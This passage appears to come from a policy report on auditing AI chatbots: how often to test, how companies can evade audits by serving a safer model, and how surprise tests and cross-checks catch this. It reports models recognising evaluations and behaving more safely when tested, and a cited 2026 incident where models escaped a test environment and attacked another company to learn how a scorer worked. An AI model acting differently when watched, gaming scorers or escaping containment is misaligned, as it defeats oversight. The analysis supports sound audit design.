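Timing matters as well as frequency. If a developer releases a new version every 60 days and the auditor tests on a random day, the result applies to the current version for an average of 30 days. Testing on release day extends this to the full 60 days. Tying audits to releases can therefore double the useful life of each test at no extra cost.

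If somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the March result may become misleading even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If important new attacks appeared four times a year, on top of four changes to the system, quarterly results would be current only 43% of the time. Repeating the same prompts wouldn't detect vulnerability to new attacks, so the tester would have to add those attacks to each round, much as China's standard requires monthly updates to its prompt banks.

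### An outdated result can still be right

In the model, a certificate is out of date after any material change, including one that makes the chatbot safer. A school probably cares more about how long it might be using a chatbot that would now fail the test. Suppose one material change in ten pushes the violation rate over the threshold, the next test always detects this, and the company then repairs the chatbot at once. With four material changes a year, the chatbot would exceed the threshold despite its last pass about 18% of the time under annual tests, 5% under quarterly tests and 2% under monthly tests.

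These figures make the case for monthly testing look much weaker. Moving from annual to quarterly tests cuts false reassurance by about 13 percentage points, but moving from quarterly to monthly cuts it by only about three more. However, these results depend mostly on the one-in-ten assumption, which is invented. A scheme could estimate the real proportion by recording how often a system that passed one test fails the next, which is a good reason to test frequently in the first years and choose the permanent interval afterwards.

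How often to audit should also depend on the potential harm. A few months of undetected decline may be tolerable in a chatbot that occasionally gives clumsy advice about essay structure. But a chatbot that talks to distressed teenagers may have thousands of conversations a day, so even 18 days of undetected decline (5% of a year) may be too long.

### Letting findings lapse

Auditing at fixed intervals wastes effort on unchanged systems and responds too slowly to changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It argues that every finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the homework chatbot, a finding might state that the violation rate is below 5% as long as the company uses the same model version,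 instructions and output filter. If the company removed the filter, the finding would lapse that day, even if the certificate had a later expiry date.

They propose three kinds of checks. Auditors would periodically assess slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would continuously track whatever changes fastest, such as drift in the system's settings and the behaviour of the interface that other software uses to reach the model.

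This division helps explain the differences between existing schemes. Illinois's annual audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which probably don't change every 60 days, so an annual interval is defensible. A year would be far too long between measurements of a violation rate, and it would be a mistake to treat the Illinois audit as a current test of the developer's newest model.

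The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom, including AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and would benefit from more auditing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the point that findings lapse needs no special evidence, since a test of one system is not a test of another. Their financial interest matters more when judging how much outside auditing is worth paying for.

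Frequency is also only half of what makes an audit convincing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit:

- At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
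- Level 2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take still less for granted. At Level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A monthly test at a low level and an annual audit at a higher one protect against different failures. If a company sent the tester a safer version of the chatbot than the one pupils use, all twelve monthly tests would be wrong in the same way. An annual audit that inspected the company's servers might discover the substitution.

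### Testing after each change

Under the same model, testing after every material change can keep results current more often than testing on a fixed schedule. If each test takes d years, the latest result describes the current system whenever no change has occurred in the past d years, which is true e^(−λd) of the time. With four changes a year and one-week tests, that is 93% of the time. Quarterly testing involves the same number of tests on average, but its results would be current only 63% of the time, even if each test were instant.

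This advantage depends on fast testing. Schellman says the AIUC-1 assessment takes most organisations around four to eight weeks, though this includes gathering documents and closing gaps as well as testing. If every triggered test took eight weeks, the results would be current 54% of the time. The same delay would also lower the figures for scheduled tests, to 34% for quarterly tests and 13% for annual ones. An eight-week assessment of Opus 5 that began on its release day would have finished four days before Opus 5.5 came out.

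A scheme can avoid the gap by requiring the test before the change takes effect. The old, tested version stays in use until the new one has passed. This delays every release, by a total of about four weeks a year if there are four releases and each test takes a week. For a homework chatbot, that delay seems acceptable. It is more harmful when the change repairs a dangerous fault, because the faulty version would stay in use during the test. A sensible exception would allow urgent repairs to take effect at once and test them afterwards.

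AIUC-1 requires companies to test internally before they deploy changes that need formal approval, but outside testing still follows the three-month schedule. A new model could therefore be in use for almost three months before an outsider tests it.

### Who decides that a change is material?

An audit triggered by an event will happen only if someone recognises the event. AIUC suggests defining a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" a system's risk, the effectiveness of its controls or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its examples include a new model version or provider, different safety settings, new instructions, new tools, more autonomy, a new group of customers, a serious incident and a newly discovered capability. It adds that if a company can show which parts of a system a change doesn't affect, a targeted reassessment is usually better than a full one.

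Almost any working product would trigger that list constantly, even though the list describes well what can go wrong. Suppose the homework company adds one sentence to the chatbot's instructions: "Stay in character when a pupil is writing a story." This looks like a minor improvement for English lessons, but it may also make the disguised self-harm requests from the earlier red-team exercise succeed much more often. An upgrade to a newer model, which everyone would call material, might make no difference. Nobody can reliably tell which changes matter without testing them.

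In practice the company usually decides which changes are significant. AIUC-1 has companies document which changes need formal approval, and suggests including changes to the model, guardrails and main instructions. SB 315 has developers describe in their own frameworks how they determine that a model is "substantially modified". China's standard leaves each provider to judge which updates are "important". Calling a change minor saves a company money and avoids delay, so it has an incentive to set a high threshold. It can do this without being dishonest, since most changes are harmless and the engineers who made them expect them to be.

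A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument. AIUC-1 gives the example of a 10% change in either direction on evaluations, but this could mean very different things for the homework chatbot. If 97% of its responses are acceptable and the trigger is a change of ten percentage points in that figure, its violation rate could quadruple from 3% to 12% without reaching the trigger. If the 10% applies to the violation rate itself, a rise from 3% to 3.3% is enough, and a tester would need about 53,000 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A scheme that uses a numerical trigger has to specify the measure and ensure the test is large enough to detect the change.

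If the homework company rents its model from a larger developer, that developer may update the model without telling it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check that a provider's policies cover automated model updates and retraining. The company could try to negotiate a contract that requires notice of updates, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

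Scheduled tests help cover changes that nobody reports. If the company misclassifies one in four material changes and tests take no time, event triggers alone keep the latest result current 75% of the time. Adding an annual test raises this to 81%, and adding quarterly tests raises it to 91%. Combining triggers with quarterly tests takes about seven tests a year, three triggered and four scheduled. Monthly tests without triggers take twelve and keep the result current only 85% of the time.

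It might be even better if the company didn't decide which changes need a full test. The auditor would automatically receive a record of every change, and a short, fixed prompt test would run after each one. A large enough shift in the results would trigger a full test. Each year, the auditor could also fully test a few randomly chosen changes that the company had classified as minor, to estimate how often that classification is wrong.

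### What continuous monitoring can detect

Even with continuous monitoring, the power to detect a change depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a monitor sends the homework chatbot 50 self-harm prompts a day. If an update raised the violation rate from 3% to 20%, comparing the day before the update with the day after would give about an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% would take the 1,500 prompts per version calculated earlier. Collecting them would take a month before the update and another month after it, by which time the company may have changed the chatbot again.

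Monitoring is therefore best at detecting sudden, large failures, such as an output filter that stops working. It can also compare the system's settings with those in the audit report and raise an alarm when they differ. That check needs no prompts and would make a finding lapse automatically. But matching settings don't show that the chatbot is safe, and a company may be unwilling to give the access the check needs.

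A monitor that sends the same 50 prompts every day also makes it easy for the company to train on them. New prompts each day would avoid this, but the monitor would need over 18,000 a year for this one risk category.

### What frequent testing costs

If the fictional service in Ofcom's example repeated its 143 person-days of work for every test, quarterly tests would take 572 person-days a year and monthly tests 1,716. Some preparation would carry over between tests. If that saved half of the 88 days spent on work other than running the prompts in each later test, the totals would fall to 440 and 1,232, which is still a lot of work for a small company with one chatbot.

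If the yearly budget for prompts is fixed, testing more often makes each test less precise. Suppose a scheme uses 12,000 prompts a year across 12 risk categories. A single annual test would use 1,000 prompts per category, and a clean result would support an upper bound of 0.3% on each violation rate. Monthly tests would use only 83 prompts per category, and a clean result would support a bound of 3.5%. However, a system may be replaced soon after its annual test, so monthly results are more likely to describe the system in use.

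A company can recover some of the lost precision by combining results from several tests, but only if the chatbot and the prompt population stay the same. Four clean tests of 59 prompts each give 236 clean prompts, which lowers the upper bound from 5% to about 1.3%. After a material change, the earlier results no longer count in full, so frequent changes keep the company from building strong evidence about any version.

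More tests also mean more false alarms. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% has a 96% chance of passing the earlier 181-prompt test once. With fresh prompts each time, its chance of passing every test in a year is 86% if tested quarterly and 64% if tested monthly. If a scheme tested monthly and withdrew certificates after a single failure, over a third of such chatbots would lose theirs each year. The scheme could instead require a larger confirmation test after a failure, as long as it counted both results.

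More frequent audits would also use up hidden prompts faster. A tester who retires each prompt after one use would need about 7,300 new prompts a year to run the earlier 1,829-prompt test quarterly, and about 22,000 to run it monthly.

There may not be enough auditors, either. Only a handful of models exceed the Illinois computing threshold now, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois requires one audit per developer, so the number of audits grows with the number of companies. Testing every such model quarterly would instead require 120 tests a year for 30 models and 800 for 200. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of audit providers, without a loss of quality, among the most urgent challenges. Until there are more providers, a short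 interval could produce many superficial audits.

For the homework chatbot, the best value is probably a short outside test before each new model version or major change to its instructions, plus a quarterly test to catch what the company has missed. The annual audit could then focus on whether the company records its changes honestly and fixes the faults that testers find. A company that updates its product twice a year could reasonably be tested less often, if the auditor can confirm that nothing else has changed.

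### Evaluators inside the company

The most frequent form of auditing is continuous, with an auditor always present. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

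An evaluator who works inside the company could learn of a change while engineers are still planning it. That would largely solve the problem of who decides which changes are material, provided that the evaluator sees all changes and can order a test. The evaluator could also test models that the company uses internally but hasn't released, which neither tests of a public product nor a customer-facing certificate such as AIUC-1 would cover.

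An evaluator who is always present at the company would know when to test and would have access to what the company would otherwise have to send. The tests themselves would be no faster or more precise. The evaluator would still need as many prompts as a visiting auditor, and would need that many again after each material change.

Embedded evaluators find it harder to stay independent. They work with a company's staff every day, so they may come to share the staff's view of which risks are serious, and they may hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues want auditors in general to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Embedded evaluators need these rules more than visiting auditors do. Rotating evaluators every year or two would also help, though each new one would take time to learn the company's systems.

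An evaluator's power depends more on the terms of the arrangement than on the job title. A company could embed an evaluator and still decide which systems that person sees, whether a failed test delays a release and what the public learns. An embedded evaluator who can't delay a release or report a failure outside the company has less power than a visiting auditor whose report the company must by law publish.

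## Surprise audits: what they can detect

Whether auditors visit once a year or work inside the company, the company usually knows who they are and which system they are testing. It could therefore give them a better-behaved system than its customers get. A surprise audit hides the date, the prompts, or the existence of the test from the company until the test happens. Hiding each one prevents a different kind of evasion.

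### Date, prompts and disguise

Suppose the homework chatbot has an output filter that blocks most self-harm advice but also blocks essay questions about *Romeo and Juliet*. Pupils complain, so the company leaves the filter off. If the company knows that the auditor will test in the first week of March, it can turn the filter on for that week. Keeping the date secret prevents the company from complying only during the audit.

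Hiding the prompts, as MLCommons does with its official set, prevents companies from training for the test. Auditing on a random date doesn't, because a company that already has the prompts can train on them at any time.

A company that recognises the auditor's account can also send the auditor's requests to a safer version of the chatbot while pupils keep using the normal one. The auditor can prevent this by making the test look like ordinary use, with an ordinary account and messages sent at a pupil's pace.

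A scheme that hides only one of these leaves the other evasions open. A random date is of little use if the prompts arrive through a special audit interface, because software can switch to the safer version as soon as the first one comes in. Sending the prompts from an ordinary account doesn't help much if the company has already trained on them.

### The argument for surprise

The case for surprise audits depends on the premises that companies can behave differently when they know they are being tested, that they gain by doing so, that surprise keeps them from knowing, and that the penalty outweighs the gain.

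Cases from social media support the first two. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to the report, Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisements.

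Other cases are more ambiguous. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm that drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. A company that constantly changes its software could produce such a difference by accident. None of these cases involves a prompt test, but a chatbot company could evade one in similar ways, perhaps to save computing costs, please users who dislike refusals, or release a model sooner.

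The third premise holds only to the extent that the company can't guess what the auditor has hidden. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party AI audits, notes the concern that organisations will game an inspection if they know when it will happen. It draws on research into physical inspections, where the inspector has to visit in person. An AI auditor can be harder to spot, but the company records every message it receives.

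The last premise is a condition that a scheme can check with numbers:

chance of an audit × chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from not complying

All the terms must cover the same period, and the chance of an audit means the chance of one happening while the company is breaking the rules. Suppose that leaving the filter off is worth £2,000 a week to the homework company. An auditor has a 1 in 52 chance of coming each week, and the test detects the missing filter 80% of the time. The penalty must then be at least £130,000 for compliance to be cheaper. If audits came monthly on average, about £11,000 would be enough.

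By the same arithmetic, a $1 million penalty would deter gains of up to $800,000 a year, assuming one random audit a year on average and an 80% chance of detection. Illinois can impose no more than $1 million for a first missed audit. That is very little for the large developers the law covers, so most of the deterrence would probably have to come from the threat of losing a certificate or customers.

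The chance of detection depends partly on the number of prompts, so a very small test is a weak deterrent even if the auditor keeps the date secret. Deterrence also works only on companies that know they are breaking the rules. A company that mistakenly believes its chatbot is safe will behave the same way before an announced audit as before a surprise one, so both are equally likely to find the fault.

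### A fixed date and a random one

If the audit always takes place in the first week of March, the homework company can leave the filter off for the other 51 weeks and gain £102,000 a year. No penalty will deter it, because the chance of an audit during those weeks is zero. Choosing audit dates at random, with the same average frequency, gives every week the same chance of an audit.

This advantage is smaller when compliance is slow to restore. A factory that has to rebuild a machine before an inspection may as well keep it afterwards. If the homework company could fix its chatbot only by retraining it for three months, a fixed yearly date would keep it compliant for longer than a week, but a filter takes only minutes to turn on and off.

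The randomness has to continue after an audit. If a scheme promises exactly one audit per calendar year on a random day, a company audited in February knows it won't be audited again until January. An independent 1-in-52 chance each week avoids this but leaves 36% of years without any audit.

Random dates also make results older on average, because the gaps between tests vary in length and most of the time falls in the long ones. Under the earlier model, with four material changes a year and tests that take no time, a fixed annual test describes the current system 25% of the time, compared with 20% for tests at random moments averaging one a year. With four tests a year, the figures are 63% and 50%.

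A scheme can get both benefits by adding short random tests to the scheduled ones. The scheduled tests limit how old the latest result can get, and the random ones make it risky for the company to switch the filter off in between. Another compromise is to test on one random date in each quarter, though the company could still switch the filter off after that test until the quarter ends.

### Why the company's audit interface is not enough

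Regulators often examine a system through a dedicated interface that the company provides. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the standard. In the proof, the company knows which result the auditor wants, so it can put a compliant model behind the audit interface. The answers are consistent with one another because they come from a real model, even though customers use a different one.

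Sending more prompts doesn't help if the homework company connects the audit interface to a different chatbot from the one used in schools, with a strict filter. Even 10,000 clean responses would show only how the substitute behaves.

A company could also use its normal model during the audit and change it afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume the company must keep giving the same answers to the audit questions, since the auditor can ask them again. Under this assumption, they prove that if the company's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling, because the model can repeat every answer the auditor has seen and behave differently everywhere else. They conclude that regulators should be able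 to do more than send questions and read answers.

### A second source of evidence

The 2023 proof also points to a solution, which is to compare the audit interface with something the company doesn't control or hasn't prepared for the auditor. The most practical option is the ordinary user interface. During the 2024 European elections, researchers compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one and found discrepancies.

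The audit can tolerate some mismatches between the two sources. In the paper's main experiment, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and it gives women a favourable result at 24% of the rate for men. The simulated company hides this from the auditor by changing 32% of the unfavourable results for women. The user interface doesn't record gender, so the auditor guesses it from first names with 94.2% accuracy. Wrong guesses cause some mismatches, so the auditor raises the alarm only when there are too many for wrong guesses to explain. The auditor used 127 of the 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

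The auditor must independently measure how many mismatches normally occur. If the company supplies the estimate instead, it can claim that mismatches are common and hide its manipulation among them. The method also fails if the company recognises the auditor on the user interface and serves the compliant model there too.

Prior knowledge can also serve as a second source. In the 2025 paper on *Robust ML Auditing*, the auditor holds a private set of questions with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair will usually make them less accurate, so an implausible number of errors suggests manipulation. The auditor has to keep the set secret because, as the paper proves, a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

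### Hiding the real questions among many

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*, the August 2026 paper that describes the Meta case, proposes a protocol in which the company knows that an audit is happening but not which of its answers matter. It first calculates how easily a company can manipulate an ordinary audit. Suppose an auditor checks 400 decisions, 200 for each of two groups, and compares the groups' shares of favourable decisions. If the gap is 0.01 above the permitted limit, the company can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

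The protocol has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of questions.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
3. The auditor retrieves a random sample of the answers through private information retrieval, a technique that lets somebody fetch records from a database without its owner learning which ones.

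The company can't correct only the answers that count, so it has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. The auditor also includes some canaries, questions whose true answers are already known from another source. If the company alters m of N answers and there are k canaries, the chance of catching at least one altered canary is:

1 − (1 − qm/N)^k

Here q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. The experiments used q = 0.8. On US data about predicted reoffending, hiding half of a racial gap required altering 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 20 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 37% to 60%. On a set of social media posts in which one group was very small, 50 canaries raised the chance of detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

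The protocol roughly doubled detection in most of the experiments, but much of that improvement comes from the set-up. The company had to hide half its gap in the ordinary audit, but all of it under the protocol to be reasonably sure of passing an unknown sample. Because the candidate set was also twice as large as the audit set, the company had to alter about four times as many answers, which doubled the share of answers altered. A different permitted limit would give a different improvement. The number of changes was calculated with a formula for how many would suffice, so a company that calculated more exactly might need fewer.

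### What carries over to prompt tests

These papers mostly study the fairness of classifiers, which give a yes or no to each case, whereas a chatbot answers in free text that can vary between attempts.

The impossibility result also applies to chatbots, because it depends only on who controls the interface. A company can put a safer chatbot behind an audit interface as easily as a fairer classifier. Auditors can still compare the audit interface with a second source, such as an ordinary account, but a single mismatch is weaker evidence for chatbots. If the audit interface refuses a prompt that the ordinary account answers, the difference may be due to chance. An auditor should therefore compare violation rates over many prompts. Sending some prompts twice through the ordinary account would show how often answers differ by chance.

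The 2024 result is harder to apply to chatbots because it relies on catching a changed model by repeating the questions, and an unchanged chatbot may also answer differently the second time. The auditor would have to repeat the whole test and compare the rates from the two runs.

The August 2026 protocol would probably be a partial success. Suppose the homework chatbot has a true violation rate of 6% and the threshold is 5%. In an ordinary test of 1,000 prompts, the company can pass by rewriting ten of the 60 bad responses. If the auditor secretly draws the 1,000 from 10,000 candidates, the company has to rewrite about 200 of 600 bad responses, bringing the rate for the whole set down to about 4%, to be 95% sure of passing. If the auditor also includes ten prompts that pupils have already shown to fail reliably, and the company doesn't recognise them, the chance that it rewrites at least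 one of them is 84% in the ordinary test and 98% with the secret draw.

But the company sees all 10,000 prompts and knows they are for an audit. Hiding the sample doesn't stop it from training on them or running them all through a chatbot with a strict filter. The auditor then depends entirely on the canaries, which would all receive safe responses. Ten prompts that reliably get unsafe responses in schools but never in the audit would be strong evidence of a substitution.

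Prior knowledge may be most useful for detecting excessive caution. A chatbot with a stricter filter than usual will probably refuse more harmless questions. An auditor who knows how often pupils get help with *Romeo and Juliet* could secretly include such questions in the test. China's standard similarly has a bank of questions that the model must answer. A sudden rise in refusals on the audit interface would suggest that the auditor was not testing the normal product.

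### Comparing the audit interface with an ordinary account

Suppose the auditor sends the same 1,000 self-harm prompts through the homework company's audit interface and through an ordinary pupil account. One grader assesses all the responses without knowing which route each came from. The audit interface produces 20 violations (2%) and the pupil account 60 (6%).

This is clear evidence of a difference between the routes. Even if no prompt failed on both, 80 prompts would have failed on exactly one, 60 of them on the pupil account and 20 on the audit interface. If both routes led to the same chatbot, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fail on either route, and a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 50,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in violation rates is about 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

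An auditor who runs 50 prompts on each route might find one violation on the audit interface and three on the pupil account even if the two routes have similar violation rates. If the four violations involve different prompts, a split at least this uneven happens by chance 63% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a difference. It doesn't show that the routes are the same either, because the auditor would need about 380 prompts per route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 6%.

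The auditor must also decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor's threshold determines how often honest companies fail and dishonest ones pass. If the auditor accuses a company whenever chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time, it will accuse about one honest company in 20. An auditor covering many companies would need a stricter threshold, or a second test with fresh prompts before accusing anyone.

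Even a real difference isn't proof of deception. The audit interface might give direct access to the model, while the pupil account adds instructions, a memory of earlier chats and an output filter. The company might also be releasing a new version to some users first. The auditor should ask the company to explain any such differences in setup before the test, then check whether the explanation fits the results. An output filter, for instance, should make the pupil account safer, so it can't explain why that account had three times as many violations.

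If the company has no good explanation, the auditor has learned something that testing through only one route could not show. The 6% is the useful result for the school because its pupils use the ordinary account.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model can sometimes detect from a conversation that it is being evaluated, even when nobody at the company knows about the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, without implying that the model is conscious.

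In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation came from a real need or was an assessment. They chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one sometimes worked badly for another.

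The reported score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested had the highest score. All three families now have newer models, and if the trend has continued, those models recognise tests at least as well.

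A high score shows that a model can recognize signs of a test when asked to look for them, not that it looks for them unprompted or behaves differently when it finds them. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which the researchers could not check. Their real conversations came from public sources, so the scores might also differ for a particular company's traffic.

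Some models mention being tested without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites such remarks in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. For some models, these remarks became more common during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite a rise from 2% to over 20% for OpenAI's o3 while OpenAI was training it to be more capable. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They also leave out cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so.

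For an audit, it matters more whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues review several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the signals linked to test awareness inside a model changed how safely it behaved. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that training OpenAI's models against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models becoming better at noticing the test.

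A model that recognizes a test doesn't always look safer. It may behave worse because it treats a simulated action as having no consequences, or it may try to exploit the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, which Charnock and colleagues cite, one of the models' main motivations was to understand how the scorer worked. That was a test of hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to self-harm prompts.

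*The Evaluation Differential* defines its title as the difference between a model's behaviour when it recognises a test and its behaviour on the same task in realistic conditions. Suppose the homework chatbot has a 2% violation rate when it recognises a test and a 6% rate otherwise, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's prompts. The auditor will measure 2.8% on average. Running the same prompts through an ordinary account won't reveal the problem, even if the company doesn't know about the audit, because the prompts look just as artificial to the model there and the average will again be 2.8%.

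Realistic prompts, such as those OpenAI creates by continuing real conversations, are the obvious remedy, but they may also contain signs of a test. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in recorded conversations with text from another model and found that the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. The company can check more directly by comparing test results with violation rates in real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

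The problem may be smaller for adversarial prompts than for other tests. Real attackers also send strange, artificial messages, often copied from one another. If a model classifies those messages as tests too, it will respond to attackers as cautiously as it does to the auditor. The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use should matter most for harm that arises in natural conversation, such as when a distressed pupil gradually moves from asking about homework to talking about self-harm. A blunt test prompt about self-harm would not resemble that conversation.

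### Practical limits

To disguise a test, an auditor needs access that any customer could get. This is easy for a public chatbot, but the homework chatbot is available only to schools, so the auditor would need a school's help. If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customer accounts, so the auditor must ask the developer for access.

The auditor must also avoid standing out. A thousand self-harm prompts from one account in an afternoon would look like an attack or a serious emergency, and the company might block the account. Sending them from fifty accounts, at one prompt per account per day, would take 20 days, and the company might change the chatbot in that time. The auditor would also have to mix the prompts with ordinary homework questions, which adds to the cost.

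A provider's terms of use may prohibit disguised tests. Some providers forbid benchmarking, as MLCommons found, and an auditor who opens accounts under false names may break other rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established practices. A compliance scheme could solve the problem more simply by certifying only providers that permit disguised tests.

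Safety also limits surprise audits. A company that receives a convincing test message from a supposedly suicidal pupil might alert the school, which would then search for a child who doesn't exist. If the chatbot can email parents, a successful attack could send one pupil's marks to a real address. A few people outside the product team could know about the test and be ready to stop it, but any of them might leak it. The more dangerous the chatbot's tools, the stronger the case for testing an isolated copy of the system, even though the audit would no longer be a surprise.

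### Unannounced tests in present schemes

None of the schemes described so far requires a prompt test on a date the company doesn't know. Illinois has developers hire their own auditors, and in China companies create the test accounts that officials use before a service opens, so in both cases the company knows a test is coming. The 2025 paper on prior knowledge says that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing of assessments that use their non-public information.

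Hidden prompts are more common, as in MLCommons' benchmark and China's government tests. Draft EU rules from March 2026 would let the European Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to a model during an evaluation, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That would make it harder for the provider to learn the prompts, but the request would reveal that an evaluation was under way. The Commission would also have to trust or verify that the logging was off.

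Unannounced assessments of leading developers are so far only a proposal. Charnock and colleagues list them as one of four options for timing embedded assessments, alongside periodic visits, visits after particular events and visits when the developer chooses, but recommend continuous access instead. An evaluator who is always present could choose what to examine each day without warning, so the developer would know the evaluator was there but not what they would check.

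For the homework chatbot, a workable rule would let the auditor test through ordinary school accounts at any time of year and compare the results with those from the audit interface. The auditor would need to send at least a few hundred prompts through each, and the contract with the company would have to allow the test in advance without naming the date or the accounts.

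## Evidence from unannounced inspections in other fields

There appears to be no published trial that compares announced and unannounced audits of AI systems. The closest thing is a pilot proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which would test how well staff at a leading AI company understand research that AI has helped to automate. Auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if staff would fail one audit in ten. The pilot would test whether the audits work, not whether surprise improves them. According to the proposal, a pilot with no findings could mean either that the staff understand the work well or that the audits can't detect when they don't.

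The evidence on surprise inspections therefore comes from hospitals, nursing homes, factories and cars. Some studies measure whether inspectors find more failures and others measure whether safety improves, and an inspection can do either without the other.

### The Danish hospital trial

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the best direct comparison, a randomised trial in Danish public hospitals. Denmark's accreditation body normally surveyed hospitals every three years, on dates the hospitals knew in advance. Of the 30 public hospitals, 23 took part. The researchers assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones.

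Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and was led to assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. At the 12 unannounced hospitals, the surveyors came about three months earlier. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated the departments they visited on 113 indicators, producing 16,202 usable ratings in all.

The surveyors found shortcomings in 4.0% of ratings at the unannounced hospitals and 3.5% at the announced ones. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer shortcomings at the unannounced hospitals to 2.5 points more). Six standards critical to patient safety also showed no significant difference. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to double the rate of shortcomings from 5% to 10%. The result rules out an effect that large, but not a rise from 3.5% to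 6%, which could matter to a scheme with a 5% pass threshold.

The hospitals took part in the trial on the condition that the results would stay unpublished and wouldn't affect their accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal incentive to prepare. If they didn't prepare, surveyors saw ordinary practice in both groups, and the trial could not have found a difference. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that managers had chosen not to prepare, but couldn't confirm them.

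The Danish result is therefore most relevant to AI audits without consequences, such as a voluntary trial run whose result stays private. A company that could lose a certificate has much more reason to prepare. It can also prepare more easily, because the homework company can turn on an output filter for every pupil at once, while a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of people. This suggests that surprise would make more difference in AI audits than it did in Danish hospitals, but nobody has measured this.

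AI audits are also easier to repeat than hospital surveys. Ratings from the same hospital tend to be similar, so the trial's 16,202 ratings were about as precise as 1,500 independent ones. More ratings from the same 23 hospitals would have added little precision, and each survey took three days. An auditor can test the same chatbot remotely many times, with and without notice, and compare the results directly.

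### Nursing homes and short-notice visits

Dutch inspectors visited the same nursing homes first without notice and later with it. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) report that the unannounced visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones, but gave the inspectors better insight into the quality of care. Announced visits were better for assessing the organisation itself, presumably because the inspectors could arrange to see the right managers and documents.

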